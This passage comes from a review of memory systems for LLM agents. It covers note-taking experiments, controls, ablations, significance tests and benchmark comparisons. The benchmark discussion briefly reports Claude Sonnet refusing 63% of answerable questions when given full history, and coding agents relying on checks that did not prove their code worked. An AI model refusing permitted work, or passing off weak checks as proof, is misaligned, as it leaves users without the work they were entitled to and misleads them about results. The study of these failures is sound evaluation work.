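**Notes during the task.** In one benchmark, Claude answers a series of questions from a database, each in a new session. After each answer, it receives the correct one and can save notes. With memory, the average score rose from 0.655 to 0.838 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 0.644 to 0.833 for Sonnet 5.5. Earlier models used the notes less well. Sonnet 4.6 saved untested guesses about why it had been wrong, while Opus 5 saved rules with the evidence that they were right.

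Instructions affected older and newer models differently. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes first on fewer than half the questions, and its score nearly doubled when the prompt told it to read them and test its guesses. Sonnet 5 read its notes about nine times out of ten without a reminder. But Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit of memory under a rule to record only failures, which fits ReasoningBank's ablation, where learning from successes alone produced most of the gain.

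Anthropic also had Claude models play the video game Pokémon Red with a folder for notes. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and earned one badge, the game's measure of progress. Fable 5 had nine files in two folders, plus a summary file, and had earned four badges.

Sonnet 3.7 made a file for every battle, item and character, and many of these soon became outdated. At one point it used 17 steps to create six files and delete nine, without making a move in the game. Fable 5 saved plans and rules that it had tested, and left out anything the screen already showed, such as its money and position. The comparison shows that better models choose better notes, but it can't show how much the smaller folder helped, because Fable 5 is a far stronger model and would probably have gone further with any notes.

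**A corrected location.** The best evidence for offline review comes from one note. Claude had to cross a mountain from west to east to reach the next city. A one-way drop near the western entrance sends the player back. Claude used a building, the Pokémon Center, as a landmark, but wrongly noted that it was on the eastern side. It concluded that it had already crossed the mountain, fell down the drop three times, and never reached the city.

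Anthropic then ran dreaming on the folder with the wrong note. Claude compared the notes with the transcripts, found the error and rewrote the note. With the corrected folder, it crossed the mountain and reached the city. This is a fairer comparison than the one between models because both runs started from the same mistake, but it is only one case. The transcripts contained the right location, and offline review couldn't have fixed a note about something that changed after the last session, such as the friend's payment address.

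**Reorganising a large store.** Dreaming can also build a small wiki of linked notes. In one test, Opus 5 built a wiki from about 350,000 company files over up to 128 sessions. An agent then answered 25 questions about the files and met 53% of the grading criteria with search alone, 48% with the wiki alone and 61% with both. The wiki gave no clear gain on some legal tasks, because a single document contained most of the answers. In one case the wiki was 1.77 times the size of the documents it described.

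Offline review can introduce new errors. While building a wiki from a set of contracts, several agents wrote to one shared table and overwrote each other's entries. A legal brief based on that wiki covered only 41 of the 57 facts graders looked for. Claude then reviewed the failure and changed the instructions so that a single agent wrote each contract's page and quoted its terms word for word. Coverage improved after the change.

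## Testing whether memory caused the gain

Anthropic got a better result after correcting one wrong note in Claude's Pokémon folder. The runs before and after the correction started from the same mistake, so the correction is the likely reason for the improvement. Most papers instead compare whole systems. A new memory system usually comes with other changes, such as a longer prompt, extra attempts or a better embedding model, and any of these can raise the score.

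### The controls

Suppose an agent solves 60% of household tasks with memory and 50% without. Each row of this table gives one condition for a sound test of whether memory caused the gain, and the false conclusion that condition prevents.

| Control | What to do | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and agent program | Give every method the same model, tools, step limit and embedding model | Memory gets credit for a better model or a better program |
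| No-memory run | Keep the rest of the prompt and leave the memory slot empty | Memory gets credit for what the model can already do, or for instructions that came with the memory |
| Raw-history run | Show the unprocessed records, in full or through plain retrieval | Clever extraction gets credit for what the original text would have achieved |
| Retries without notes | Allow as many attempts, with the same success signal | Lessons get credit for extra chances |
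| Equal budget | Count all tokens and model calls, including those that build the memory | A method's design gets credit for extra computation |
| Several task orders | Shuffle the task stream and rerun it from an empty memory | A lucky order looks like a better method |
| Held-out set | Freeze the memory and test it on new tasks | Remembered answers look like general lessons |

**Same model and program.** The embedding model is easy to overlook when matching systems. *MemDelta* (Wang, 2026) varied one component at a time on 500 LongMemEval questions. Changing only the embedding model in a plain retrieval system changed accuracy by 6.2 points. Mem0 beat plain retrieval by 11 points when the retrieval used MiniLM, a small open embedding model, but lost by 1.2 points when it used a commercial one. A paper could therefore report either result depending on the baseline's embedding model, which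 is unrelated to Mem0's design.

Two methods run on the same model and agent program can still differ in more than one way. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) adds a learned controller to G-Memory, a memory shared by a team of agents. Comparing it with plain G-Memory isolates the controller's effect, but comparing it with any other method also changes how the memory stores information.

ReasoningBank's prompt tells the agent to discuss at every step whether to use each memory item. This may help by making the agent think longer, whatever the items contain. A fair no-memory control keeps such instructions and leaves the memory section of the prompt empty, as Suzgun and colleagues did with their empty cheatsheet.

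The raw-history control can give the model either the full history or plain retrieval over it, and the better version depends on the model. In Wang's tests, GPT-4o-mini scored 49.8% with the full history and 47.2% with retrieval, a difference that could be chance. Gemini did 14 points better with the full history. Claude Sonnet did 31 points better with retrieval, partly because it refused to answer 63% of the questions when it had the full history. A paper that tests only the weaker version for its model makes its own memory look better. *Memory Tax* (2026) uses retrieval over the raw text as its main baseline, with one and two rounds of search.

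On a task stream, ExpeL's extra tries at each task count toward its score. *Is One Score Enough?* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares ExpeL with and without these tries on six benchmarks. Without them, its average gain over no memory fell from 15.9 to 4.6 points with Qwen3-8B and from 14.8 to 4.8 with MiniMax-M2.7. The extra tries also give ExpeL better material for its rules, so having more chances to succeed may not explain the whole drop. Giving an agent three tries at each task without any notes would show how much retrying helps by itself.

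**Equal budget.** Agents with memory can use far more tokens than agents without it. In the same experiments with Qwen3-8B, ExpRAG and ExpRecent used 4.3 to 4.7 times as many tokens as the no-memory agent, G-Memory used about 13 times as many, and the DC-RS version of Dynamic Cheatsheet used 36 times as many.

Setting one limit for all methods doesn't necessarily give them equal budgets. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026), the limit was 2,048 tokens of memory, but the raw-history control used about 2,000 on average and a control with rewritten memories used about 1,500. Different limits can also result in the same budget. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) describes tests that limited agents to 25% or 50% of their peak history length, with a minimum of 6,000 tokens. If an agent's history peaks at 10,000 tokens, both limits are raised to 6,000, so the two conditions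 are identical. In one set of tests, this happened to every pair of 25% and 50% conditions.

Using the same top-k for every method doesn't make the comparison fair either, since one stored item may be a sentence and another a whole run. *Memory Tax* instead matches the share of each store that the model reads. This is fairer to stores with large items, but 1% of a big store is much more text than 1% of a small one, so papers should also report the number of tokens read.

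The token budget should cover building the memory as well as solving tasks. Pu and colleagues compared COUNTERMEM with three versions of ReasoningBank at 6 million tokens each, but that total excludes the tokens used for offline training. They also don't specify how the 6 million tokens were split between building the memory and solving tasks.

**Several task orders.** *LifeMem* runs Synapse with GPT-4o-mini on several benchmarks in turn, and Synapse keeps adding to its memory throughout. Its ALFWorld score was 48.5% after the ALFWorld stage, 50.8% after ScienceWorld, 40.3% after WebShop and 44.8% at the end. The model and the test tasks stayed the same, so the score depended on what else was in the memory at the time.

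**Held-out set.** EDV's scores on τ²-bench came from the tasks that had built its memory, so they don't measure whether the lessons help on new tasks. Testing on new tasks fixes this, but some of those tasks should only look like the old ones. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) tests the same 60 memories on three groups of tasks: tasks each memory should help with, tasks of the same kind that it shouldn't help with, and random tasks. Because every group uses the same memories, a difference between groups can't come from some memories being better than others.

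### Damaging the memory on purpose

Another test leaves the memory in the prompt but damages its content. If the agent relies on that content, its score should fall. Zhao and colleagues ran this test on four methods, using 13 models and nine benchmarks, in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (ICML 2026). They call an agent faithful to its experience if damaging the experience changes its behaviour.

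They did not run every method with every model:

| Method | What the prompt contains | Models |
|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | Past runs and rules | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and six smaller Qwen3 models |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet (DC-RS) | Similar past answers and the cheatsheet | GPT-4o |
| ReasoningBank | Memory items only | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B |
| G-Memory | Curated runs, the agents' own runs and summaries | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B |

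The benchmarks were HotpotQA, FEVER, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro engineering (knowledge questions), AIME and Game of 24 (mathematics), and ALFWorld, WebArena and WebShop (acting in an environment). The researchers damaged raw and condensed experience in different ways:

| Damage | Raw experience (past runs) | Condensed experience (rules and summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Keep the heading, delete the runs | Keep the heading, delete the text |
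| Shuffle | Put each run's steps in random order | – |
| Corrupt | – | Replace some key words with error markers |
| Irrelevant | Use runs from unrelated tasks | Use general remarks, such as one about literary genres |
| Filler | – | Use meaningless symbols |

Removing or emptying the past runs lowered the scores of ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet on most tasks. Damaging or deleting the rules or cheatsheet usually made little difference. Larger Qwen3 models scored higher but were no more sensitive to damaged rules, even though each model wrote its own rules and the larger models should have written better ones.

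These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Method and model | Benchmark | Damage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Memory, Qwen3-235B | ALFWorld | Irrelevant curated runs | 78.4 | 47.8 |
| G-Memory, Qwen3-235B | ALFWorld | Agents' own runs emptied | 78.4 | 71.6 |
| G-Memory, Qwen3-235B | ALFWorld | Filler for summaries | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| G-Memory, GPT-5.2 | ALFWorld | Agents' own runs shuffled | 75.4 | 47.0 |
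| ExpeL, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | HotpotQA | Any damage to the rules | 53 | 47–56 |
| ExpeL, Qwen3-32B | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Any damage to runs or rules | 62 | 63–65 |
| ExpeL, Qwen3-32B | MuSiQue | Any damage to runs or rules | 48 | 43–47 |

ALFWorld has 134 test tasks, so G-Memory solved 41 fewer with the irrelevant runs and one fewer with the filler. The last two rows are question-answering sets of 100 questions each, which Zhao and colleagues added to the main nine. On those two sets, even damaging the runs did not matter.

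The ReasoningBank result poses the biggest problem for methods that store lessons, because its prompt contains no past runs that could overshadow the stored items. Removing the items lowered success on all four WebArena sites tested, but corrupted items, irrelevant items and filler did about as well as the real ones, and sometimes slightly better. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent benefits from having a block of text in the prompt, or from its format. The instruction to discuss each item could be part of the reason, if it stayed in the prompt when the researchers swapped the items.

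### Why summaries had so little effect

Zhao and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that many summaries are too vague or don't fit the current task. In one case, a user asked how much refund to expect for a cancelled order, including shipping. A memory item advised against opening an order's details if the total was already visible. The agent followed this advice and wrongly reported $2,126.32. Without memory, it opened the details and found the right amount, $365.42.

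Another cause may be how the model processes its prompt. The researchers used integrated gradients, a way to estimate how much each part of the input affects the output. The rules had little influence in any layer of the Qwen3 models, past runs had a moderate influence, and the current run dominated the later layers. However, they measured this just before the agent's final action, when advice about how to start a task could already have had its effect.

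The third cause is the task itself. Models already know enough to answer many knowledge questions, so neither runs nor rules add much.

The refund case also limits what the study shows, because the agent read the advice and followed it. If memory items help on some tasks and mislead on others, the average can stay flat even though the agent uses them constantly. Nakayashiki's agents also acted on specific lessons, choosing the worse tool far more often after a bad lesson than after an irrelevant note.

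The two kinds of damage also differ in severity. An irrelevant run gives the agent wrong steps to copy, while a remark about literary genres gives it nothing to act on. The corrupted rules remain partly readable. In the published example, one still includes the instruction to look up the exact name when search results conflict. A harder test would swap in a plausible but wrong lesson, such as "take the object straight to its destination" for the mug task.

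In ExpeL, past runs replace the fixed worked examples, so removing them also removes the agent's only demonstration of the command format. The irrelevant-run condition still shows the format, so it is the more useful test of whether relevance matters.

The study shows that beating a no-memory agent isn't enough to prove that the lessons caused the gain, though it doesn't show that agents always ignore lessons. A control that replaces the lessons with filler text takes little extra work, and any paper about condensed experience should include one.

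### What a single average hides (SeqMem-Eval)

Even a genuine average gain can include losses. Dong and colleagues built SeqMem-Eval, which retests an agent on earlier tasks as its memory changes. It uses two measures for this. Let $a_i(s)$ be 1 if the agent solves the $i$-th task with its memory as it stood $s$ updates after the first attempt, and 0 otherwise. In a stream of $T$ tasks, backward transfer after $t$ more updates is an average over the first $N = T - t$ tasks:

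$$\text{BWT}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(a_i(t) - a_i(0)\bigr).$$

A negative value means that later updates hurt performance on earlier tasks. Forgetting compares the final result with the best one along the way:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl(\max_{0 \le s \le t} a_i(s) - a_i(t)\Bigr).$$

An invented example with four tasks shows how they differ:

| Task | First attempt | After 1 update | After 20 updates |
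|---|---|---|---|
| Clean mug | failed | solved | failed |
| Clean plate | solved | solved | solved |
| Desk lamp | solved | solved | failed |
| Hot potato | failed | failed | solved |
| Accuracy | 50% | 75% | 50% |

After 20 updates, the agent has lost two tasks that it could solve earlier, so forgetting is 50%. Backward transfer is +25 points after one update and zero after 20, so its final value doesn't reveal this loss.

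Dong and colleagues tested eight memory set-ups, including versions of ExpRAG, ExpRecent, AWM, ExpeL and G-Memory. An update often did little for the task that prompted it. Backward transfer to that task, BWT(1), was often below 5 points and sometimes negative. ExpRecent's backward transfer could turn negative once a task dropped out of its window of recent runs, while ExpRAG's mostly stayed near zero. Forgetting generally increased as the stream went on.

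Some of that forgetting is probably noise. An agent with no memory that solves a task half the time would show 25% forgetting on average after two checks and 47% after five, because the best score so far tends to rise with more checks. Both models ran with settings that make their answers vary, so their forgetting scores need to be compared with those of a no-memory agent tested on the same schedule.

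The held-out results are easier to interpret. This table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the task stream and on new tasks of the same kind. On APIBench, the model writes calls to machine-learning tools.

| Method | ALFWorld, stream | ALFWorld, held-out | APIBench, stream | APIBench, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.9 | 75.0 | 64.5 | 67.8 |
| AWM | 51.4 | 58.3 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| ExpeL, one try | 59.3 | 58.3 | 70.6 | 66.7 |
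| ExpeL, up to three tries | 79.3 | 62.5 | 82.0 | 73.3 |
| G-Memory | 62.9 | 70.8 | 80.8 | 67.5 |

G-Memory's 16-point gain on the APIBench stream disappeared on new tasks. On ALFWorld's held-out set, every method in the table did worse than the no-memory agent. That set has only 24 tasks, though, so ExpeL, at 62.5%, solved just three fewer than the no-memory agent.

Memory built from one subject can also hurt performance on another. After learning from a stream of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B did slightly better on AIME but worse than the no-memory agent on physics questions. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) identifies similar problems in coding agents, such as applying an R method for writing files to a C++ project. Other agents relied on a check that didn't prove their code worked.

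SeqMem-Eval also measures how far an agent's running average falls from its peak. On ALFWorld, AWM's fell from 100% to 51.4%, but the no-memory agent ended at 52.9%, so the drop may reflect easier early tasks rather than damage from memory. Dong and colleagues used one fixed task order and caution that their results may not hold for other orders.

### How large a difference could be chance?

Benchmarks are finite, so two equally good agents will rarely get the same score. Ouyang and colleagues tested ReasoningBank on 684 WebArena tasks: 187 on the shopping site, 182 on shop administration, 180 on GitLab, 106 on the forum and 29 that span several sites. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the no-memory agent solved 277 tasks (40.5%) and ReasoningBank solved 334 (48.8%). If each task is an independent draw, the standard error of the difference is

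$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.405 \times 0.595}{684}+\frac{0.488 \times 0.512}{684}} \approx 0.027,$$

or 2.7 percentage points. The gain of 8.3 points is 3.1 standard errors. Two equally good agents would differ by that much only about twice in a thousand comparisons. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about 3 to 14 points, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

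On the 29 multi-site tasks, the scores were 10.3% and 13.8%, or three tasks and four. The standard error of the difference is 8.5 points, more than twice the difference itself. Two agents that each solve 12% of such tasks would differ by at least one task about 84% of the time. Distinguishing a gain of this size from chance would take about 680 tasks.

The same arithmetic applies to ablations. On the 187 shopping tasks, two versions that each solve about half the tasks need to differ by about 10 points to make chance an unlikely explanation, so the 3.2 points gained there by learning from failures could be due to chance. In the faithfulness study, the 31-point drop on ALFWorld is far larger than chance would likely produce, but the 6.8-point drop from emptying the agents' own runs is not. With 100 questions, as on HotpotQA, the threshold is about 14 points, so a flat result there doesn't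 rule out a moderate effect.

This formula treats the two agents as if they had attempted different tasks. Since they attempt the same ones, a paired test is usually more sensitive. McNemar's test uses only the tasks that exactly one agent solved. Suppose ReasoningBank alone solved 107 tasks and the no-memory agent alone solved 50. If memory made no difference, each of those 157 tasks would be equally likely to have been solved by either agent. The gap of 57 would then be about 4.5 standard deviations from zero, which is stronger evidence than the 3.1 above. Readers can run this test only if the paper publishes the result for each task.

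The evidence is also weaker because task outcomes are not independent. WebArena has about four near-identical tasks per template. If these always succeeded or failed together, the standard error would double to about 5.4 points, and a gain of 8.3 points would no longer be convincing. Online memory also links tasks, because one bad early lesson can affect many later ones.

The formula also does not account for variation between runs. Ouyang and colleagues ran their agents at a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness to the model's choices. Ye and colleagues found a much smaller gain when they averaged three passes in a somewhat different set-up. Measuring this variation requires repeated runs, each with a fresh memory and a different task order.

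Testing many versions also raises the risk of a false positive. Among 20 independent comparisons with no real effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes the usual 5% threshold. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* reduces this risk by applying the Holm correction to its McNemar tests. The correction sets a stricter threshold when there are more comparisons. For 20 comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.25% (5% divided by 20), the next smallest below 5% divided by 19, and so on until one fails.

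## Results when methods are run side by side

Several benchmarks run many memory methods with the same model, tasks and agent program, so they meet some of the conditions for a sound test better than most single-method papers. However, three of the four main ones below include a method that their own makers designed, so they are not neutral.

### Evo-Memory

Wei and colleagues turn ten datasets into task streams. Four are interactive: ALFWorld (134 tasks), BabyAI (112 navigation tasks on a grid), PDDL (60 planning puzzles) and ScienceWorld (90 experiments). The table shows success rates in percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, except the last column, which shows the four-environment average with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

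| Method | ALFWorld | BabyAI | PDDL | ScienceWorld | Average | Average, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18 | 51 | 17 | 10 | 24 | 27 |
| History | 50 | 48 | 65 | 32 | 49 | 30 |
| ReAct | 51 | 57 | 75 | 44 | 57 | 32 |
| A-MEM | 48 | 46 | 62 | 33 | 47 | 31 |
| Mem0 | 51 | 48 | 65 | 37 | 50 | 31 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet (DC-RS) | 50 | 52 | 62 | 34 | 50 | 30 |
| AWM | 49 | 53 | 60 | 34 | 49 | 30 |
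| ExpRecent | 66 | 63 | 53 | 49 | 58 | 39 |
| ExpRAG | 74 | 62 | 72 | 46 | 63 | 46 |
| ReMem | 92 | 73 | 83 | 62 | 78 | 50 |

The baseline's success rate is 24%. History, which seems to put earlier interactions in the prompt without a memory module, reaches 49%. A-MEM, Mem0, Dynamic Cheatsheet and AWM all finish within two points of History. Nearly all of their gain over the baseline therefore came from something they share with History, and their ways of storing and retrieving text added almost nothing.

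ReAct, in which the model writes a thought before each action, keeps nothing from one task to the next, but it averaged 57%, more than any of those four memory methods. ExpRecent matched it, and ExpRAG beat it by six points. Most of that lead came from ALFWorld, where tasks repeat the same few patterns and ExpRAG scored 74% to ReAct's 51%. On PDDL, ExpRAG did slightly worse than ReAct. With Gemini, no method beat the baseline's 61% on BabyAI.

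ReMem, which did best, adds editing to ExpRAG's retrieval. At each step the model can do one of three things:

- **Think:** write some reasoning about the task.
- **Refine:** reconsider the retrieved runs. In the published prompt, the model does this by listing the numbers of the runs it wants removed.
- **Act:** carry out a command, which ends the step.

The model can think and refine several times before it acts. For the clean-mug task, suppose the search returns one run where the agent cleaned a plate and another where it examined a mug under a desk lamp. The agent could remove the lamp run, reason that the mug needs washing, and then go to the sink.

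ReMem's 15-point lead over ExpRAG combines the effects of thinking and pruning. Thinking alone may explain a good part of it, since ReAct beat History by eight points. ReMem's 21-point lead over ReAct is a better estimate of what memory adds to an agent that already thinks before acting. ReMem also cut the average ALFWorld run from 22.6 steps to 11.5.

Wei and colleagues designed the three methods that scored highest in their comparison, ExpRecent, ExpRAG and ReMem. They ran the main experiments with one fixed task order. When they sorted the ALFWorld and ScienceWorld tasks by difficulty, ExpRAG averaged 57% going from easy to hard and 69% going from hard to easy. That 12-point gap is twice ExpRAG's lead over ReAct in the main table. ReMem was steadier, at 77% and 81%.

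Storing failures without filtering them hurt ExpRAG badly in some settings. ReMem stayed at 92% on ALFWorld with Claude but fell from 66% to 57% with Gemini, so how well it prunes bad examples depends on the model.

On single-turn questions, where the model answers once and takes no actions, the gains were small. Claude averaged 54% at baseline, 59% with ExpRAG and 58% with ReMem, while AWM lowered its average to 48%. ReMem raised Gemini's average from 59% to 65%. The gain shared by both models was on ToolBench, a test of choosing the right software tool, where ExpRAG raised the score from 76% to 88% with Claude and from 71% to 87% with Gemini. The small overall gains fit the finding that ReMem helps more when the tasks in a dataset are more similar. Tasks within ALFWorld and within PDDL are much alike, while the questions within GPQA and within AIME have less in common.

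### MemEvolve

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *MemEvolve*, rebuilt twelve existing systems in one codebase, called EvolveLab. Each system has four parts:

- **Encode** turns a run into something worth keeping, such as a tip, a workflow or a piece of code.
- **Store** adds it to a database, file or graph.
- **Retrieve** picks entries for the current task.
- **Manage** cleans up the store, for example by merging or deleting entries.

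In Wei and colleagues' notation, the update $U$ consists of encode, store and manage, and $R$ is retrieve. Splitting the update this way shows that older systems rarely clean up their memory. Seven of the twelve have no management step in this classification. ExpeL is one of the seven even though the original deletes rules based on their counts, so the rebuilt version may differ from it here.

The comparison uses Flash-Searcher, a web-research agent, with GPT-5-mini. GAIA has 165 questions, xBench 100 and WebWalkerQA 170. The last column shows the total number of correct answers across all three.

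| Memory | GAIA (%) | xBench (%) | WebWalkerQA (%) | Correct, of 435 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1 | 69.0 | 71.2 | 304 |
| Generative Agents | 66.7 | 70.0 | 72.4 | 303 |
| Voyager | 69.7 | 68.0 | 73.5 | 308 |
| DILU | 66.7 | 69.0 | 72.9 | 303 |
| ExpeL | 66.1 | 64.0 | 69.4 | 291 |
| AWM | 67.3 | 71.0 | 72.4 | 305 |
| Mobile-E | 69.1 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 304 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 68.5 | 65.0 | 72.9 | 302 |
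| MemEvolve | 73.3 | 74.0 | 74.7 | 322 |

None of the seven existing systems gained more than four correct answers on the 435 questions. ExpeL lost 13, and the paper suggests that ExpeL's prompts suit short household and question-answering tasks better than long research tasks.

MemEvolve searches for a better memory design. It runs each candidate on 60 tasks, ranks the candidates by success, cost and delay, and keeps the best one. A model then reads that design's runs, looks for faults such as failed retrievals, and writes the code for three new versions. After three rounds, the winning design stays fixed. The search that produced the design in the table used a separate benchmark, TaskCraft, and none of the questions in the table.

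The winner answered 18 more questions than the agent without memory, a gain of 4.1 points with a standard error of about 3 points if the two runs are independent. Each question cost about the same as it did without memory, not counting the hundreds of runs in the search. The existing systems had no comparable tuning for web research.

The paper's headline gain of "up to 17.06%" is in percentage points and comes from one model on one benchmark, Kimi K2 on WebWalkerQA, where the score rose from 52.4% to 69.4%. Kimi K2 gained only two points on xBench. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 2.0 to 7.3 points on the four benchmarks.

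### EvoMemBench

*EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 memory methods, run on DeepSeek-V3.2, with three models that have no memory module, and includes no method of its own. It classifies memory by scope (lasting for one task or carrying over between tasks) and by content (knowledge for answering questions or experience in carrying out actions).

**Knowledge within one task.** The questions come from MemoryAgentBench, a test in which a system reads a long text in chunks. Memory helped DeepSeek find old facts, raising its score on the LongMemEval part from 32.3% alone to 50.3% with keyword search and 52.0% with Mem0. Memory hurt when facts changed. On questions about one changed fact, DeepSeek scored 65% alone, 54% with keyword search and 49% with Mem0. Gemini 3 Flash beat every memory method overall by only reading the text, but it is a different model, so this comparison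 is more useful for choosing a model than for judging whether memory works.

In tests within a single task, the agent makes a long series of tool calls, and the program cuts the oldest history once the prompt reaches a limit. ReasoningBank, updated after every turn, raised success from 28.5% to 43.0% with a limit of 16,000 tokens, from 35.5% to 49.5% with 32,000, and from 39.5% to 48.0% with 128,000. Two methods that compress the history into a short note scored slightly below the agent without memory at 16,000 tokens, possibly because tool calls need exact names and values.

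The results at 64,000 tokens look faulty. One group of 50 tasks has scores such as 73.2% and 72.8%, although a success rate over 50 tasks must be a multiple of 2%. Those scores are also about 30 points above the same methods' scores at other limits, so the column may contain a different measure.

**Knowledge carried between tasks.** In this setting, groups of questions share a rulebook or other background text. Wang and colleagues conclude that memory helps on hard tasks and can hurt on easy ones. DeepSeek without memory scored 52.1% on easy questions and 0.0% on hard ones, while ACE scored 44.8% and 13.0%.

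"Easy" and "hard" were defined by DeepSeek's score without memory. A group of questions that it failed through bad luck therefore counts as hard, and a fresh attempt would probably score higher with or without memory. The reverse happens with easy questions. Averaging over the easy, medium and hard groups removes this effect and gives average scores of 21.6% without memory, 24.8% with ACE, 21.5% with ReasoningBank and 20.0% with Mem0.

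Even ACE's small lead is unreliable, because its 13.0% on hard questions is the unweighted average of four categories, one of which has only nine hard questions. ACE answered three of those nine correctly, which accounts for 8.3 of the 13.0 points.

Carrying actions between tasks is the setting closest to the other methods in this reference. The table shows success rates in percent, pooled from published scores and weighted by the number of tasks.

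| Method | Tool use (200) | Web search (270) | ALFWorld (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no memory | 45.0 | 65.9 | 67.5 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 63.5 | 70.7 | 73.0 |
| Embedding search | 65.5 | 70.0 | 75.5 |
| Mem0 | 53.0 | 74.8 | 69.0 |
| A-MEM | 56.5 | 73.3 | 82.0 |
| AWM | 54.5 | 73.7 | 76.5 |
| ACE | 43.0 | 69.6 | 71.0 |
| ReasoningBank | 68.5 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| MemEvolve | 57.5 | 68.1 | 75.5 |
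| Gemini 3 Flash, no memory | 69.5 | 73.7 | 54.5 |

Wang and colleagues compare families of methods and find that retrieval works best for tool use, general long-term memory (such as Mem0 and A-MEM) for web search, and procedural memory (such as AWM and ReasoningBank) for the household tasks in ALFWorld. Their explanation is that tool use repeats similar calls, web search needs accumulated evidence, and household tasks need routines.

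The individual methods don't follow this pattern well. ReasoningBank, a procedural method, had the highest pooled success rate in both tool use and web search. A-MEM, which stores linked notes from conversations, did best on ALFWorld. With 200 tasks, a difference of less than about nine points could easily be chance, so most of the ranking within each column is uncertain. The large gains on tool use for ReasoningBank and both kinds of search are less likely to be chance.

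ACE did worse than no memory on tool use because of one category, trading, where it solved 14% of tasks, compared with 54% without memory. Wang and colleagues also built memories in one environment, froze them and used them in another. Tool-use memories mostly helped in other tool-use environments. ALFWorld memories often made no difference or hurt performance when the type of household task changed.

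### EvoAgentBench

*EvoAgentBench* (2026) compares three methods developed outside EverMind, the company behind the benchmark: ReasoningBank, GEPA and Memento, which retrieves the most similar past case with its plan and outcome. Each method builds its memory from 528 training tasks, and the agent then attempts 267 different test tasks. The tasks cover web research, programming puzzles, bug fixing in real projects, and office work. Gao, Hu and colleagues, who wrote the paper, mostly work at EverMind, which has an interest in the results because it also makes EverOS, one of the memory systems on the benchmark's public leaderboard.

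The design ensures that every test task shares at least one reusable procedure with a training task, such as a way to debug or to verify an answer. A model extracts these procedures from runs by several agents, and models and human experts merge the duplicates. If a method doesn't help, the reason is therefore not a lack of related experience in the training tasks.

A reference condition gives the agent skills written from these procedures and retrieves the right ones using labels that the other methods don't get. It estimates how much an agent could gain if skill writing and retrieval both went well.

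The table shows the gain in percentage points over using no memory. The rows by agent program and by type of task are averages of the published results, and each result comes from three runs.

| | Memento | ReasoningBank | GEPA | Reference skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −2.4 | +3.6 | +1.2 | +7.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +1.5 | +2.4 | +3.5 | +10.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.7 | +0.4 | +5.7 | +5.8 |
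| OpenClaw agent | −0.8 | +0.9 | +2.0 | +7.5 |
| Nanobot agent | −0.2 | +3.4 | +5.0 | +8.4 |
| Web research | +2.4 | +1.4 | +2.4 | +6.2 |
| Programming puzzles | +3.2 | +3.5 | +4.2 | +7.9 |
| Bug fixing | −5.8 | +1.8 | +8.3 | +9.7 |
| Office work | −1.8 | +2.1 | −0.8 | +8.0 |

Each method was tested on 24 combinations of model, agent and task type. Memento lowered the score in seven, ReasoningBank in six, GEPA in four and the reference skills in none. Gao and colleagues rule out noise as an explanation for the gap. That seems right for the averages but too strong for individual combinations, where standard errors are mostly 3 to 6 points and many losses are smaller.

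With the Nanobot agent and Qwen3.5-27B, Memento cut bug-fixing success from 45.8% to 9.5%. Without this result, Memento's average change for that model would be about +2.5 points instead of −2.4. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to badly matched cases, though Memento gained 2.9 points on the same tasks and model with the OpenClaw agent.

They also conclude that the bottleneck lies in how methods extract and retrieve experience. The reference condition can't separate the effects of extraction and retrieval, because both its skills and its retrieval are better. The procedures used to write its skills also determined which tasks went into the test set, which favors those skills. The test set includes only tasks with known overlap with training, so gains on ordinary work would probably be smaller.

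Memory didn't reliably reduce the number of turns either. On the Gemma model, all three outside methods increased the average by more than 10%, even where they barely raised the score.

EverOS doesn't appear in the paper, but it is on a separate leaderboard on EverMind's *EvoAgentBench* project page, which uses different task splits and adds a set of mathematics problems. Averaged over the leaderboard's 20 combinations, EverOS gained 4.5 points, GEPA 2.5, ReasoningBank 1.8 and Memento 0.3. EverOS still lost points in eight of the 20. On mathematics, scores fell in 13 of the 16 results. EverMind explains that problems from different branches use the same words, such as "triangle" and "vertex", so the search returns a method for the wrong kind of problem. It advises adding a skill to the prompt only when the skill clearly fits, since the agent is no worse off without one.

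These splits affect the results more than the choice of method does. On the leaderboard, ReasoningBank raised the bug-fixing score of OpenClaw with the 397B model by 40 points, from 25.0%. In the paper, with the same agent and apparently the same model, it lowered the score by 5.4 points, from 66.7%. The leaderboard's bug-fixing test has only 26 tasks.

*EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 coding, data and office tasks. The agent either works without skills, writes a skill before it starts, or writes one after a first run and then tries again from scratch. The second condition is a useful control because a skill written beforehand can't contain any experience, so it shows how much comes from planning alone. The effects were mixed, and the cost of writing the skills sometimes outweighed the benefit.

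### Gains over no memory

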